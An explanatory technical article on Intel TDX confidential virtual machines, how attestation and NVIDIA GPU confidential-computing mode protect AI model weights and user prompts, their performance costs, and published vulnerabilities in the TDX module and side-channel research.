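# Intel TDX confidential virtual machines and their use in protecting AI models and user data

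## How TDX isolates a virtual machine and proves what it runs

Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is a feature of Intel's Xeon server processors. It runs a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory that the software managing the physical server cannot access. It also produces signed evidence of what the virtual machine loaded, so a remote customer can check the machine before sending it anything secret.

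TDX addresses an old gap in encryption. Encryption protects data on a disk and data crossing a network, but a processor needs data unencrypted to compute on it, so on an ordinary cloud server that data is readable in memory. The hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, can copy any page of a customer's memory, as can an administrator who controls the hypervisor or an intruder who has broken into it. A contract may forbid this, but nothing in the machine prevents it. A company that rents such a server to run its AI model therefore exposes the model's weights and its users' prompts to anyone who controls the hypervisor.

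A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the rest of the computer, including the operating system, cannot read or change. A virtual machine that runs inside a TEE is a confidential virtual machine, and Intel calls one protected by TDX a trust domain (TD). According to Intel's attestation service documentation (2025), the aim is to exclude the host platform from the TD's trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

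Intel's older technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects only the sensitive part of a program, which the application places in a protected region of memory called an "enclave" (Cybernetica, *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, 2025). This keeps the trusted computing base small, but developers have to split their programs to fit, a difficulty that Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026) calls the technology's main problem. TDX can run an existing operating system and its applications more or less as they are, but the customer then has to trust everything inside the virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines. The main difference from TDX is that AMD relies on a separate security processor on the chip, while Intel relies mostly on signed software running on the main cores.

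### Building a trust domain

That software is the TDX module. According to the Linux kernel documentation, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), a processor mode that Intel created for it, inside a memory range that the hardware closes to everything else. A loader checks Intel's signature on the module before loading it into this range. Hardware registers then record the module's hash and security version, according to an Intel white paper. The source code of both the module and the loader is public.

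The hypervisor keeps its usual job of deciding which virtual machine runs when, and on how much memory. What it loses is the power to carry out the sensitive operations itself. It has to call the module, which checks each request before acting on it. In the specification that Intel (2025) publishes for the module, building a TD goes roughly like this:

1. The hypervisor requests a new TD and gives up some pages of memory for the module's records about it.
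2. The hypervisor assigns the TD a key ID, and the processor generates a random encryption key under that ID. The key stays in the memory-encryption hardware, where no software can read it, the module included.
3. The module fixes the TD's settings, such as the processor features it may use and whether debugging is on.
4. The module sets up protected page tables, which translate the TD's own addresses into physical ones, and copies in the first pages of code. These normally hold the virtual machine's firmware. As the pages go in, the module adds their addresses and contents to a running hash.
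5. The hypervisor requests finalisation. The module closes the hash, and only then will it let the TD run.

The closed hash is the TD's build-time measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code or configuration that a machine has loaded. The hypervisor selected every page that went into the build and could have included malicious ones. The module does not check whether the pages are malicious; it only ensures that the hash reflects them.

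A running TD has private and shared memory, and one bit in each address marks which kind it refers to. Private addresses go through the protected page tables, which only the module can change. Shared addresses go through ordinary page tables that the hypervisor controls, and the hypervisor can read whatever the TD puts in shared memory. The module also keeps a table of every physical page and its owner, so the hypervisor cannot map one page into two TDs. The hypervisor also cannot replace a private page with a blank one without the TD noticing, because a new private page stays unusable until software inside the TD accepts it. When the TD pauses, the module saves the processor's registers in protected memory and clears them before the hypervisor resumes.

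A TD uses shared memory to communicate with the outside world. The host controls the network cards and disks, so the TD must encrypt data before sending it to them through shared pages. Data sent to a GPU also goes through shared pages unless the hardware supports trusted I/O, which lets a device access private memory directly.

### Encryption and integrity

The memory controller encrypts private memory with AES-XTS, a cipher mode that its designers intended for disks. For each 16-byte block of data P it computes the ciphertext

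C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES encryption under the TD's key, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), and T is a "tweak" that depends on the key and on the block's physical address. Thanks to the tweak, the same data at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts. But nothing in T changes with time. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice on the wires to the memory chips. A counter for every block would prevent this and would cost both memory and speed. Intel went without one, and the memory-bus attacks of 2025 exploited the repetition.

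Encryption also does not stop anyone from altering data, since altered ciphertext still decrypts, but to noise. TDX offers two levels of protection against this. With logical integrity, the hardware keeps one tag bit for each 64-byte line of memory to show that the line belongs to a TD. If the hypervisor overwrites the line, the tag clears, and the TD's next read triggers a fault instead of returning garbage. Cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit authentication code for each line, which also catches changes made directly to the memory chips. A random change passes this check about once in 268 million (2^28) attempts, and a single detected failure ends the TD, so guessing is unlikely to succeed. However, an attacker with access to the hardware can record a line with its code and later put both back, and the processor will accept the old pair as valid. Intel acknowledges in a white paper that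 TDX does not defend against this kind of replay.

### How a remote party checks a trust domain

These protections are of little use to a customer who cannot tell a TD from an ordinary virtual machine presented as one. In attestation, the hardware signs its measurements so that a remote party can check what is running.

The build-time measurement covers only what was in memory before the TD started. For the boot loader, the operating system and whatever follows, the TD has four runtime registers of 48 bytes each, all zero at the start. Software in the TD cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend them, by the rule

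new = SHA-384(old || event)

where "event" is the hash of the item about to load, || joins two strings end to end, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each stage of the boot process hashes the next stage before starting it. The final value therefore depends on every item and on their order. A dishonest first stage could of course record false hashes, but the first stage is the firmware, and the build-time measurement would give it away.

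Suppose a company expects its TD to load an operating-system kernel with hash K and then a startup file with hash D, both recorded in the same register. The company computes R₁ = SHA-384(0 || K) and R₂ = SHA-384(R₁ || D), and writes R₂ into its policy as the only acceptable value. If a dishonest employee of the cloud provider edits the startup file so that it copies decryption keys into shared memory, the file's hash changes to D′ and the register ends at SHA-384(R₁ || D′), which is not R₂. The company's check fails and it sends no keys. The employee cannot repair the register afterwards, because that would require finding an event that hashes the wrong value into exactly R₂, which would take something like 2^384 guesses. TDX does not stop the altered machine from starting or running. The company's secrets are protected because it refuses to send them unless the register matches R₂.

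The registers reach the company in two steps. First the TD requests a report from the processor and supplies 64 bytes of its own to include. The processor assembles the measurements, settings and version numbers, and adds an authentication code computed with a key that never leaves the chip. Only the same machine can verify that code. The TD then passes the report to the quoting enclave, an SGX enclave on the same server, to turn it into something outsiders can check. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for cloud providers, the enclave confirms that the report comes from its own machine and signs it with a private key. The signed document, called the quote, travels through the host's software, which can delay or drop it but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature.

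Trust in the signature depends on a chain of keys and certificates that leads to Intel. When a server first boots, its firmware prepares a manifest of its processors. Intel's registration service checks that they are genuine and issues a certificate for the server's provisioning certification key. That key certifies the quoting enclave's key, and Intel's root certificate is at the top of the chain. The server has to register again if anyone adds or swaps a processor. In effect, the customer trusts Intel, which signs the TDX module and certifies the hardware, instead of the cloud operator.

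Any party can verify a quote, and Intel lets that party decide what to check. Verifiers usually check the signature and its chain, the versions of the TCB components, the measurements, and the 64 bytes that the TD supplied. A careless verifier can make a mistake with any of these. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft standard for expressing TDX evidence, lists a debug flag among the TD's attributes. The host can read the memory of a TD in debug mode, so a verifier that skips the flag may accept an authentic signature from a TD whose memory is exposed. The 64 bytes can prove that the quote is fresh if they contain a random number that the verifier has just sent. They can also contain the hash of a public key, which lets the verifier encrypt data to the TD. Without that binding, a host could forward a genuine TD's quote but receive the verifier's data itself.

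Even a careful verifier can use attestation only to identify the code that is running, not to establish that the code is secure. A web server with a bug that leaks its users' prompts will still pass the check if its hash matches the expected value.

### What TDX defends against

TDX's designers treat the entire host as hostile: the hypervisor, the host operating system, the firmware outside the TCB, the administrators and the other tenants. TDX is meant to keep a TD's memory and processor state secret and intact against software attacks from any of these. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as reducing the attack surface that a virtual machine exposes to its host.

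TDX does not guarantee availability. The hypervisor still controls scheduling and memory, so it can deny a TD resources or shut it down at any time. Intel says in its white paper that preventing denial of service by the host is not a security objective. This is reasonable, since someone who owns a server can always cut its power.

The exclusion of physical attacks on the memory bus is more contentious. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that a device placed between processor and memory could defeat the protection on current Xeon servers, and Intel (2025) replied in a security announcement that such attacks remained out of scope. This position is consistent with the design, because encryption without a counter cannot withstand someone who can record the bus for long enough. A customer who distrusts the cloud's administrators must therefore still trust whoever has physical access to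 the servers. Intel's list of TDX documents includes a December 2025 paper on "Platform Ownership Endorsements", which Intel describes as a way for remote parties to establish who physically controls the hardware. An endorsement can identify that party but cannot prevent it from attaching a probe.

### Old firmware and TCB recovery

Intel sometimes patches bugs in the processor's microcode, the TDX module and the quoting enclave, and a customer needs to know whether a server has the patches. Each component therefore carries a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a security flaw. According to the IETF draft, a quote contains these numbers in a 16-byte array, with the module's version in the first two bytes. Hardware records the module's number when the module loads, so an operator cannot run an old module and report a newer version.

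Intel calls the whole procedure TCB recovery. Intel releases the repaired component under a higher version number, then updates the reference data that verifiers use so that the lower number counts as out of date. An unpatched server can still produce a quote with a valid signature, but comparing the quote with the reference data shows that the server is out of date. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the flaws that affect each processor family. The verifier decides whether to reject an outdated server immediately or give its operator a few weeks to update it.

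Verifiers use cached copies of the reference data, which Intel currently sets to expire 30 days after download. A verifier that refreshes its copy only at expiry could keep treating a vulnerable server as up to date for most of a month. If the fix changes platform firmware other than the TDX module, the operator must also register the server with Intel again.

### From the first specification to the end of SGX

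Intel published the module's *Architecture Specification* in September 2020. Working hardware arrived in early 2023, when four cloud providers began previews on selected servers with 4th-generation Xeon processors, and general availability came with the 5th generation, according to slides from Intel (2024). Version 1.5 of the module added live migration, which moves a running TD from one server to another, but this feature later turned out to have serious flaws. Version 1.5 also let operators update the module without shutting down the TDs that depend on it. Version 2.0 adds trusted I/O under the name TDX Connect, and Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support it.

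In October 2026, Intel announced that its next server processor, Diamond Rapids, would be the last to include SGX, and that its work on confidential computing would concentrate on TDX, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. This made TDX a replacement for SGX, which it had not been at launch, when SecurityWeek reported that it built on SGX. Support for existing SGX servers will continue into the early 2030s. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027, according to Roach (2026) in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, so the change will take years to spread through data centres.

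LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. That seems right for ordinary cloud customers, but SGX users that now attest a small, carefully reviewed component will have to attest a virtual machine, including its operating system. Antipov points out that such organisations will need to rethink their designs. He reports that Intel plans to extend TDX Connect to accelerators, support post-quantum cryptography and improve attestation, and that it is working with NVIDIA to align processor and GPU protections.

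The post-quantum item matters for quotes because attestation on today's TDX processors uses ECDSA, according to Intel's description of its certificate service. A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, and let someone forge a quote for a TD that does not exist.

### What will sign quotes without SGX

The end of SGX poses a problem for TDX because the quoting enclave is an SGX enclave. Intel's engineers had been working on a solution for months before the announcement, and much of it is visible in the patches they submitted to the Linux kernel.

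The main replacement moves quote generation into the TDX module. *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026) introduces code that lets the module generate a quote without a separate quoting service on the host. The format of the evidence also changes to follow DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, an industry framework in which each layer of a booting system measures the next one and certifies a key for it. The result is a chain of certificates that starts in the hardware and ends at the software making the claim. A DICE quote carries all its evidence with it, whereas under the SGX scheme a server must first obtain a certificate from an Intel service. The included evidence makes DICE quotes much larger. *Increase Quote buffer size to 128KB* (Kuppuswamy, 2026), a patch from February, gives a typical size of under 8 kilobytes for SGX-based quotes and about 100 kilobytes for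 the new ones. In the same discussion, another Intel developer, Dan Williams, said future post-quantum signatures might push the buffer to 4 megabytes or more.

*Add in-kernel Quote generation* (Fang, 2026) confirms that new TDX modules can produce a quote without an SGX enclave. In a later message, Fang adds that the module implements several attestation schemes, some of which use the S3M as part of a plan for attestation without SGX. The S3M is a microcontroller in each processor package, separate from the main cores. Only the TDX module can use the channel set aside for TDX, and the host kernel never accesses the S3M directly. Fang gives post-quantum cryptography as one reason for this arrangement, since Intel can change the signing method by releasing a new module, without requiring changes to Linux.

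There may be a third route. The pre-production version of Intel's certificate service offers identity data for a "TDX Quoting TD" as well as for the existing quoting enclave. Judging by the name, this appears to be a small trust domain that does the enclave's job, but the listing doesn't include how Intel plans to use it.

Intel released its specification of the quoting extension in February 2026 as a draft for community review and has not yet listed it as final. Fang writes that TDX can fall back to the existing SGX quoting flow where DICE is unavailable, so verifiers will probably have to accept both kinds of quote into the 2030s. The new scheme removes an enclave and a host-side service from the quoting path, but it makes the security of every quote depend on additional code in the TDX module and, for some schemes, on the firmware of the S3M, a microcontroller about which Intel has published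 very little. Fang mentions that a public document on the S3M has been withdrawn.

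## Extending the protection to NVIDIA GPUs and releasing model weights

Large AI models run on GPUs, which TDX does not protect. A GPU has its own memory and must hold the model's weights there unencrypted to compute on them. On an ordinary server, the host can read that memory, along with the GPU's control registers, through address windows on PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. The host can also record or alter the traffic on the link. A TD that sent its weights to an ordinary GPU would therefore expose them to the hypervisor.

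NVIDIA introduced confidential-computing mode (CC mode) on its H100 GPU in 2023 to close this gap. CC mode blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine, which either TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can provide. CC mode needs this virtual machine because the GPU's driver runs on the processor and holds the encryption keys for the link, and every prompt and weight file passes through the processor's memory on its way to the GPU. If the driver ran in an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could copy the keys and decrypt the traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for the same reason, an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

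### How CC mode works on the H100

NVIDIA has published few details of CC mode. Gu's team, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of the design by adding logging code to the open-source parts of the driver and reading NVIDIA's patents. Their server had AMD processors, but the GPU's side of the mechanism depends little on the processor brand.

An operator turns on CC mode by changing a setting stored on the GPU board and resetting the GPU. After the reset, a small security processor boots first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, handles several of the security functions. An operator can load modified firmware onto the board, but the GPU will not run it without a valid signature.

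The GPU also needs attestation, because a signature doesn't show that firmware is current or that the operator has turned CC mode on. NVIDIA burns a unique device key into fuses on each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. At startup, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. Each report can hold 64 measurements. A verifier compares these with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware release, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

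The driver and the GPU next agree on a shared secret through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions with them. From this secret they derive 44 keys: six for the management processor, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of TDX machines on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, gives the same total.

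About 90% of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot reach, and a firewall hides most of the control registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions from the host. With CC mode off, 7.94% returned a non-zero value; with it on, 0.02% (1,042 positions) did. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these positions are for, and the researchers called on it to explain why they need to stay readable.

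Data passes between the TD and the GPU through a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory. To send a block of weights, the TD encrypts it in private memory with a session key and writes the result to the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the same route in reverse. Both ends keep a counter that goes up with every message and is used in the encryption, so the check fails if the host replays an old message. TDX's memory encryption has no such counter, so the PCIe link is better protected against recording and replay than the server's own memory.

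The host can read the whole staging buffer, some of which is unencrypted. Gu's team found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the management processor but leaves most of the accompanying metadata in plain text. A host could use this metadata to follow the GPU's activity, and might make the GPU skip or repeat commands by changing it. The duration of some transfers also reveals their approximate size. None of these leaks exposes weights or prompts directly.

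CC mode does not encrypt GPU memory at run time, so the weights and prompts are in plain text inside the GPU, protected only by access control, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA's reasoning is that the H100's memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU. An attacker can put a probe between a server's processor and its memory modules, but probing the H100's memory would require cutting open the package, which would probably destroy the chip. The threat model excludes that attack. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU compute at full speed.

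Leftover data could reach the GPU's next user, so SEC2 overwrites memory pages as the driver frees them, following signed commands that the host cannot forge. When the GPU resets, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it.

### From encrypted weights to a user's prompt

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for companies that want to run proprietary models on hardware they do not control. Suppose an AI company offers its model to a hospital, on servers that a separate hosting company operates. Following NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the deployment would go like this:

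1. The AI company builds and signs a virtual machine image that contains the inference software, and encrypts the weights. It gives the decryption key to a key-release service, with a policy that lists the measurements it will accept. The hosting company receives the encrypted weights and can see only how large they are. The hospital sees nothing of them.
2. The hosting company turns on CC mode and starts the image as a TD with the GPU attached. It can see how much memory and how many GPUs the TD uses. There are no secrets in the TD yet.
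3. A verifier sends the TD a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. Software in the TD collects a TDX quote and a GPU attestation report, both tied to the nonce. The evidence consists of hashes, version numbers and settings, so it does no harm if the hosting company reads it. The AI company learns what is running, and the hospital can check the same evidence.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. Old evidence, unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature leads to a rejection. Otherwise the key-release service sends the key to the TD over an encrypted channel. Neither the hospital nor the hosting company can read it.
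5. The TD decrypts the weights in private memory, encrypts them again with the session keys and passes them to the GPU through the staging buffer. The hosting company can observe the timing and volume of the transfer, but the content is ciphertext. The hospital cannot see the weights either.
6. The hospital's application opens an HTTPS session that ends inside the TD, and sends a prompt. The hospital sees the prompt and the answer. The hosting company sees when messages pass and roughly how long they are. The AI company should see neither prompt nor answer.

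The last step depends on the image, which the AI company wrote. TDX would not stop that image from logging prompts or sending them to the AI company, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists both a malicious image and logging by the application among the dangers the architecture does not address. The hospital can restrict which outside addresses the TD may contact. It can also ask for a source-code review, or for a build process that lets an auditor produce the same image and compare the hashes. Without such measures, the hospital has only the image's hash to rely on. The AI company is in a stronger position because it wrote the code and can withhold the key.

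If the HTTPS session ends at a gateway outside the TD, the gateway decrypts the traffic and whoever runs it can read the prompts. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that handles unencrypted prompts or weights to be inside the attested boundary.

The key-release service must also be trusted, since a dishonest administrator could change its policy and send the key to an unprotected machine. NVIDIA's sequence places the service on the customer's premises, so the AI company needs to keep control of the policy and protect the service. According to CENSUS, an external service lets the AI company cut off access later by refusing to release the key. This takes effect only when the TD next starts, because a running TD already has the key and the decrypted weights.

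### Tying the GPU to the trust domain

Intel's certificates authenticate the quote and NVIDIA's authenticate the GPU report, so a verifier could find both genuine even though they came from different machines. For example, a dishonest host could have a TD on machine A, where the GPU is in ordinary mode, and a GPU in CC mode on machine B. If the verifier accepts the two documents separately, the host can submit A's quote with B's report. The key would then go to machine A, and the weights could end up on a GPU whose memory the host can read.

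A shared nonce alone does not prevent this, because the host can pass the same nonce to both machines. The driver inside the TD prevents it by requesting the GPU report over its own SPDM session, so the report comes from the GPU that shares its session keys. The verifier can rely on this only if the TD's measurements cover the driver. Because trust in the GPU depends on the TD, Intel recommends combined attestation over checking the GPU alone. An attacker who can forge a quote can use a GPU report from another machine, as TEE.fail showed in 2025.

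*Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues from Intel and NVIDIA, describes a service that combines the checks. Software in the TD gathers both sets of evidence with a single call. Intel's service checks the quote, forwards the GPU report to NVIDIA's service and returns one signed result. The design releases decryption keys to the TD only after both checks succeed. Intel planned to support the H100 in the first half of 2024.

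In April 2025, CENSUS reported that compatibility problems prevented combined attestation on Google Cloud, where it was testing early-access machines with TDX and H100 GPUs. Its engineers linked the TD and GPU evidence manually. A server program in the TD created a key pair and a certificate, and the TD put the client's nonce and the certificate's hash into its quote. The client checked the quote, connected to the server over HTTPS, confirmed that it was using the same certificate and requested the GPU's attestation through that connection. Since only the TD had the certificate's private key, the GPU evidence must have come through the TD. However, the server chose the nonce for the GPU check, so the client had to rely on the TD's code to ensure that the GPU evidence was fresh.

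The test also showed that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself, a gap that a customer could easily miss. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session, so the TD's own measurements have to cover the driver, for instance through a hash of the whole file system. The build-time measurement is not enough, because the driver loads later.

CENSUS also criticized Google for not publishing the source code of the TD's firmware, although customers could confirm that the firmware was Google's. A customer who used TDX to avoid trusting Google would still have had to trust Google's firmware inside the TD.

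### What the protection costs

In CC mode the GPU computes as fast as usual, but communication with the CPU is slower. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* attributes this to the small delay added when the driver protects each batch of work it submits to the GPU, and to the lower bandwidth of encrypted transfers.

The bandwidth limit matters most when a model is loading. Take a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, or about 70 GB of weights. On early H100 systems, the processor could encrypt data for the GPU at about 4 GB per second, while the PCIe link has a nominal rate of about 64 GB per second. The transfer times are

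70 GB ÷ 4 GB/s = 17.5 s

70 GB ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 1.1 s

so encryption makes the transfer about 16 times slower. In practice the difference is often smaller, because a disk may not deliver the weights at anything like 64 GB per second. Once the weights are in GPU memory they stay there, and each request sends very little data. A prompt of 8,000 tokens at four bytes per token is 32 kilobytes, which takes 8 microseconds even at the encrypted rate. A server that loads one model and runs it for weeks will hardly notice the extra seconds, but one that swaps models every few minutes will.

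In steady use, the delay on each submission matters more. NVIDIA's 2026 post reports a test on HGX B300 GPUs, from its newer Blackwell generation, with a TDX host. The test used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with CC mode on and off, at seven loads from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with prompts of about 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. CC mode lowered throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%.

The post advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal, but only two of the 14 configurations reached 98%, and the average loss was 3.9%. The software also included changes NVIDIA had made to reduce the slowdown from CC mode, so an operator with an older version may lose more performance. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token of an answer, but the results table omits it.

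An independent test found the largest penalty in that delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, compared a single H100 in a TDX machine with ordinary execution. At a fixed request rate, the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while throughput fell by 17.7% and 21.1%. With a fixed number of requests kept open instead, throughput fell by between 11.5% and 20.2%. The larger model also reached its maximum load earlier in CC mode.

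*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an older study of the H100, reported more favourable results, with an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Several of its authors work for Phala Network, which sells confidential computing. The lower overhead for larger models seems to conflict with Wang's finding, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It probably gives the GPU less work per submission than Mistral-7B does, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the total time.

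A service that needs 100 GPUs without CC mode would need about 108 with it based on NVIDIA's worst figure, and between 122 and 127 based on Wang's fixed-rate figures. NVIDIA's result is a reasonable guide for a large model on Blackwell GPUs with up-to-date software, and Wang's is better for a small model on a single H100.

Two other studies suggest that software can recover much of the performance loss. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the slowdown on Blackwell to the encrypted data path rather than the GPU, because the same bottleneck produced the same figure on two different machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports software and configuration changes that make confidential inference perform nearly as well as ordinary inference.

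### What Blackwell and trusted I/O change

The Qwen model in NVIDIA's test has about 400 GB of weights, and a B300 has 288 GB of memory, so the model has to be split across GPUs. GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. The first releases of CC mode on the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, according to Gu and colleagues. Someone who could tap NVLink might therefore read the data. On Blackwell, CC mode encrypts NVLink traffic and supports up to eight GPUs in NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems.

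Trusted I/O would remove the staging buffer by giving a device direct access to private memory. Hardware at each end of the PCIe link would encrypt the traffic. In today's CC mode, software has to encrypt each transfer and place it in shared memory, which takes processor time and can lead to mistakes such as the unencrypted metadata.

Under TDX Connect, Intel's version, the host starts the process by contacting a security component in the GPU over SPDM. Trusted software on the processor side checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the TD, which decides whether to accept the device. The GPU then marks its trusted requests with a special bit, and the TDX module controls which private pages they can reach. The server's memory-management hardware for devices blocks all others from accessing those pages. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base. A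 GPU with compromised firmware could read or alter any private page that the TD had opened to it, whereas with a staging buffer it can access only what the TD places there.

Trusted I/O needs support from the processor, GPU, operating system and driver, and that support has not arrived all at once. According to release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, cited by Gu and colleagues, both the H100's generation and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers. Linux added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. NVIDIA's B300 test used an older kernel, so its results almost certainly include the staging buffer's overhead.

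CC mode with a staging buffer is available now. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* covers the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, and lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors for TDX. However, the setup NVIDIA describes as validated ran on AMD processors. Ubuntu has included TDX host support by default since version 25.10, but hosts on the long-term release 24.04 need a special build. TDX Connect requires Xeon 6, so servers with the Xeons on NVIDIA's list must keep the staging buffer even after the GPU software supports trusted I/O.

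## Known vulnerabilities and what each one breaks

Researchers have broken TDX's protection through flaws in the TDX module and the components around it, through side channels, and with hardware attached to the memory bus. Side channels leak information through effects such as timing or cache use.

| | Module flaws | Side channels | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Control of the host's software | Control of the host's software | A short visit to a server, plus control of its software |
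| What fails | Secrecy and integrity of the TD's memory | Secrecy of data that affects timing or memory accesses | Secrecy, integrity and attestation |
| Can a patch fix it? | Yes | Partly, mostly through changes to software inside the TD | No, the fix needs new hardware |
| Model weights | Exposed | Safe unless the decryption key leaks | Exposed |
| Prompts | Exposed | Mostly recoverable | Exposed |

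### Flaws in the TDX module

Every trust domain (TD) on a server depends on the same TDX module, so one bug can expose them all. Google reviewed version 1.0 with Intel in 2023 and found several vulnerabilities, although it had no TDX hardware to test on. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code, largely for live migration and running virtual machines inside a TD. Google reviewed the new code in 2025, this time on TDX hardware and with help from its Gemini model. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) reports five vulnerabilities. Four could leak the module's memory to a malicious hypervisor or TD. The fifth, CVE-2025-30513, gave a hypervisor full control of a TD.

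That flaw was in the way a TD is imported to a new server. The module on the destination server rebuilds the TD from encrypted records, one of which contains its attributes, including the debug flag. The module checked that the flag was off when it read that record. But because an import takes a while, the module let the host interrupt it, and it still classed the TD as uninitialised during the pause. The hypervisor could then call the function that builds a new TD, which allows the debug flag to be on. This function could change the attributes and then reject the request because of some other error, without undoing the change. When the import resumed, the module did not check the attributes again.

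Once the flag was on, the host could read the TD's memory, which on a model server holds users' prompts, the key to the weights and the session keys for the GPU. The researchers used one machine as both source and destination, so a dishonest operator would not have needed a second server.

Only migratable TDs were exposed, because other TDs never go through the import process. A TD's attributes, which appear in its quote, show whether it is migratable, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to one that is. Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that blocks the ordinary build function once an import has started.

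Intel (2026) rated the flaw 8.4 out of 10. Its February advisory covers module versions up to 1.5.20 on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and up to 2.0.12 on most Xeon 6 processors. Intel distributed the fixes between September and December 2025 but planned to begin TCB recovery only after public disclosure on 10 February 2026. Until then, a verifier that relied on Intel's reference data would probably have accepted a vulnerable server as up to date. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

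One of the lesser flaws, CVE-2025-32007, let a hypervisor read up to 8 kilobytes beyond a buffer in the module's memory. This would reveal the memory layout and the secret guard value that make other bugs in the module harder to exploit, but would not expose a TD directly.

Servers with the February fixes needed another update in August 2026, when Intel disclosed three more flaws in versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16. Intel employees found all three. The most serious, an authentication error rated 7.0, could let an attacker read or alter protected data. Another could disclose data, and the third could crash the system. On the same day, Intel disclosed two flaws in the Xeon 6 processors themselves. The first is an error in how the processor handles overlapping protected memory ranges, which an attacker who controls low-level firmware could exploit (Intel, 2026). The second is a less severe information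 leak (Intel, 2026). Intel fixed both with microcode and planned a TCB recovery for the second.

Before a TD moves, a helper called the migration trust domain checks the destination and exchanges the keys that protect the transfer. Google's reviewers left this helper out of their review because it was not ready. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026), a vulnerability listing from November, describes a flaw that lets a privileged attacker bypass authentication in the helper. Intel scored the flaw 9.3, the highest severity score so far. OffSeq had no record of anyone exploiting it.

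An AI company that hosts valuable weights has good reason to reject all migratable TDs. The operator must then restart a TD and reload the model whenever the server needs maintenance that would otherwise involve moving the TD.

### Side channels

The hypervisor cannot read a TD's memory, but it can get indirect information about the TD's activity because it controls when the TD runs and shares the processor's caches with it.

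Single-stepping exploits the hypervisor's control over scheduling. Suppose a program processes a secret key one bit at a time, squaring a number for every bit and also multiplying it when the bit is 1. For the key 1011, it performs square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply. A hypervisor that interrupts the TD after every instruction can distinguish the two operations and read the key from their order.

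To counter this, the TDX module measures how long the TD ran before each interruption. If the time is suspiciously short, the module runs a random number of further instructions before it returns control to the hypervisor. In 2024 researchers at the University of Lübeck published TDXdown, which evaded the check by slowing the processor's clock so that a single instruction appeared to take a normal amount of time. They also found a way to count instructions while the countermeasure was active. Intel acknowledged in its security announcement *TDXDown* (2024) that the first technique defeated the purpose of the countermeasure, and changed the module. In 2025 Rauscher and colleagues defeated the countermeasure again with TDXploit, which single-stepped TDs with over 99.99% accuracy.

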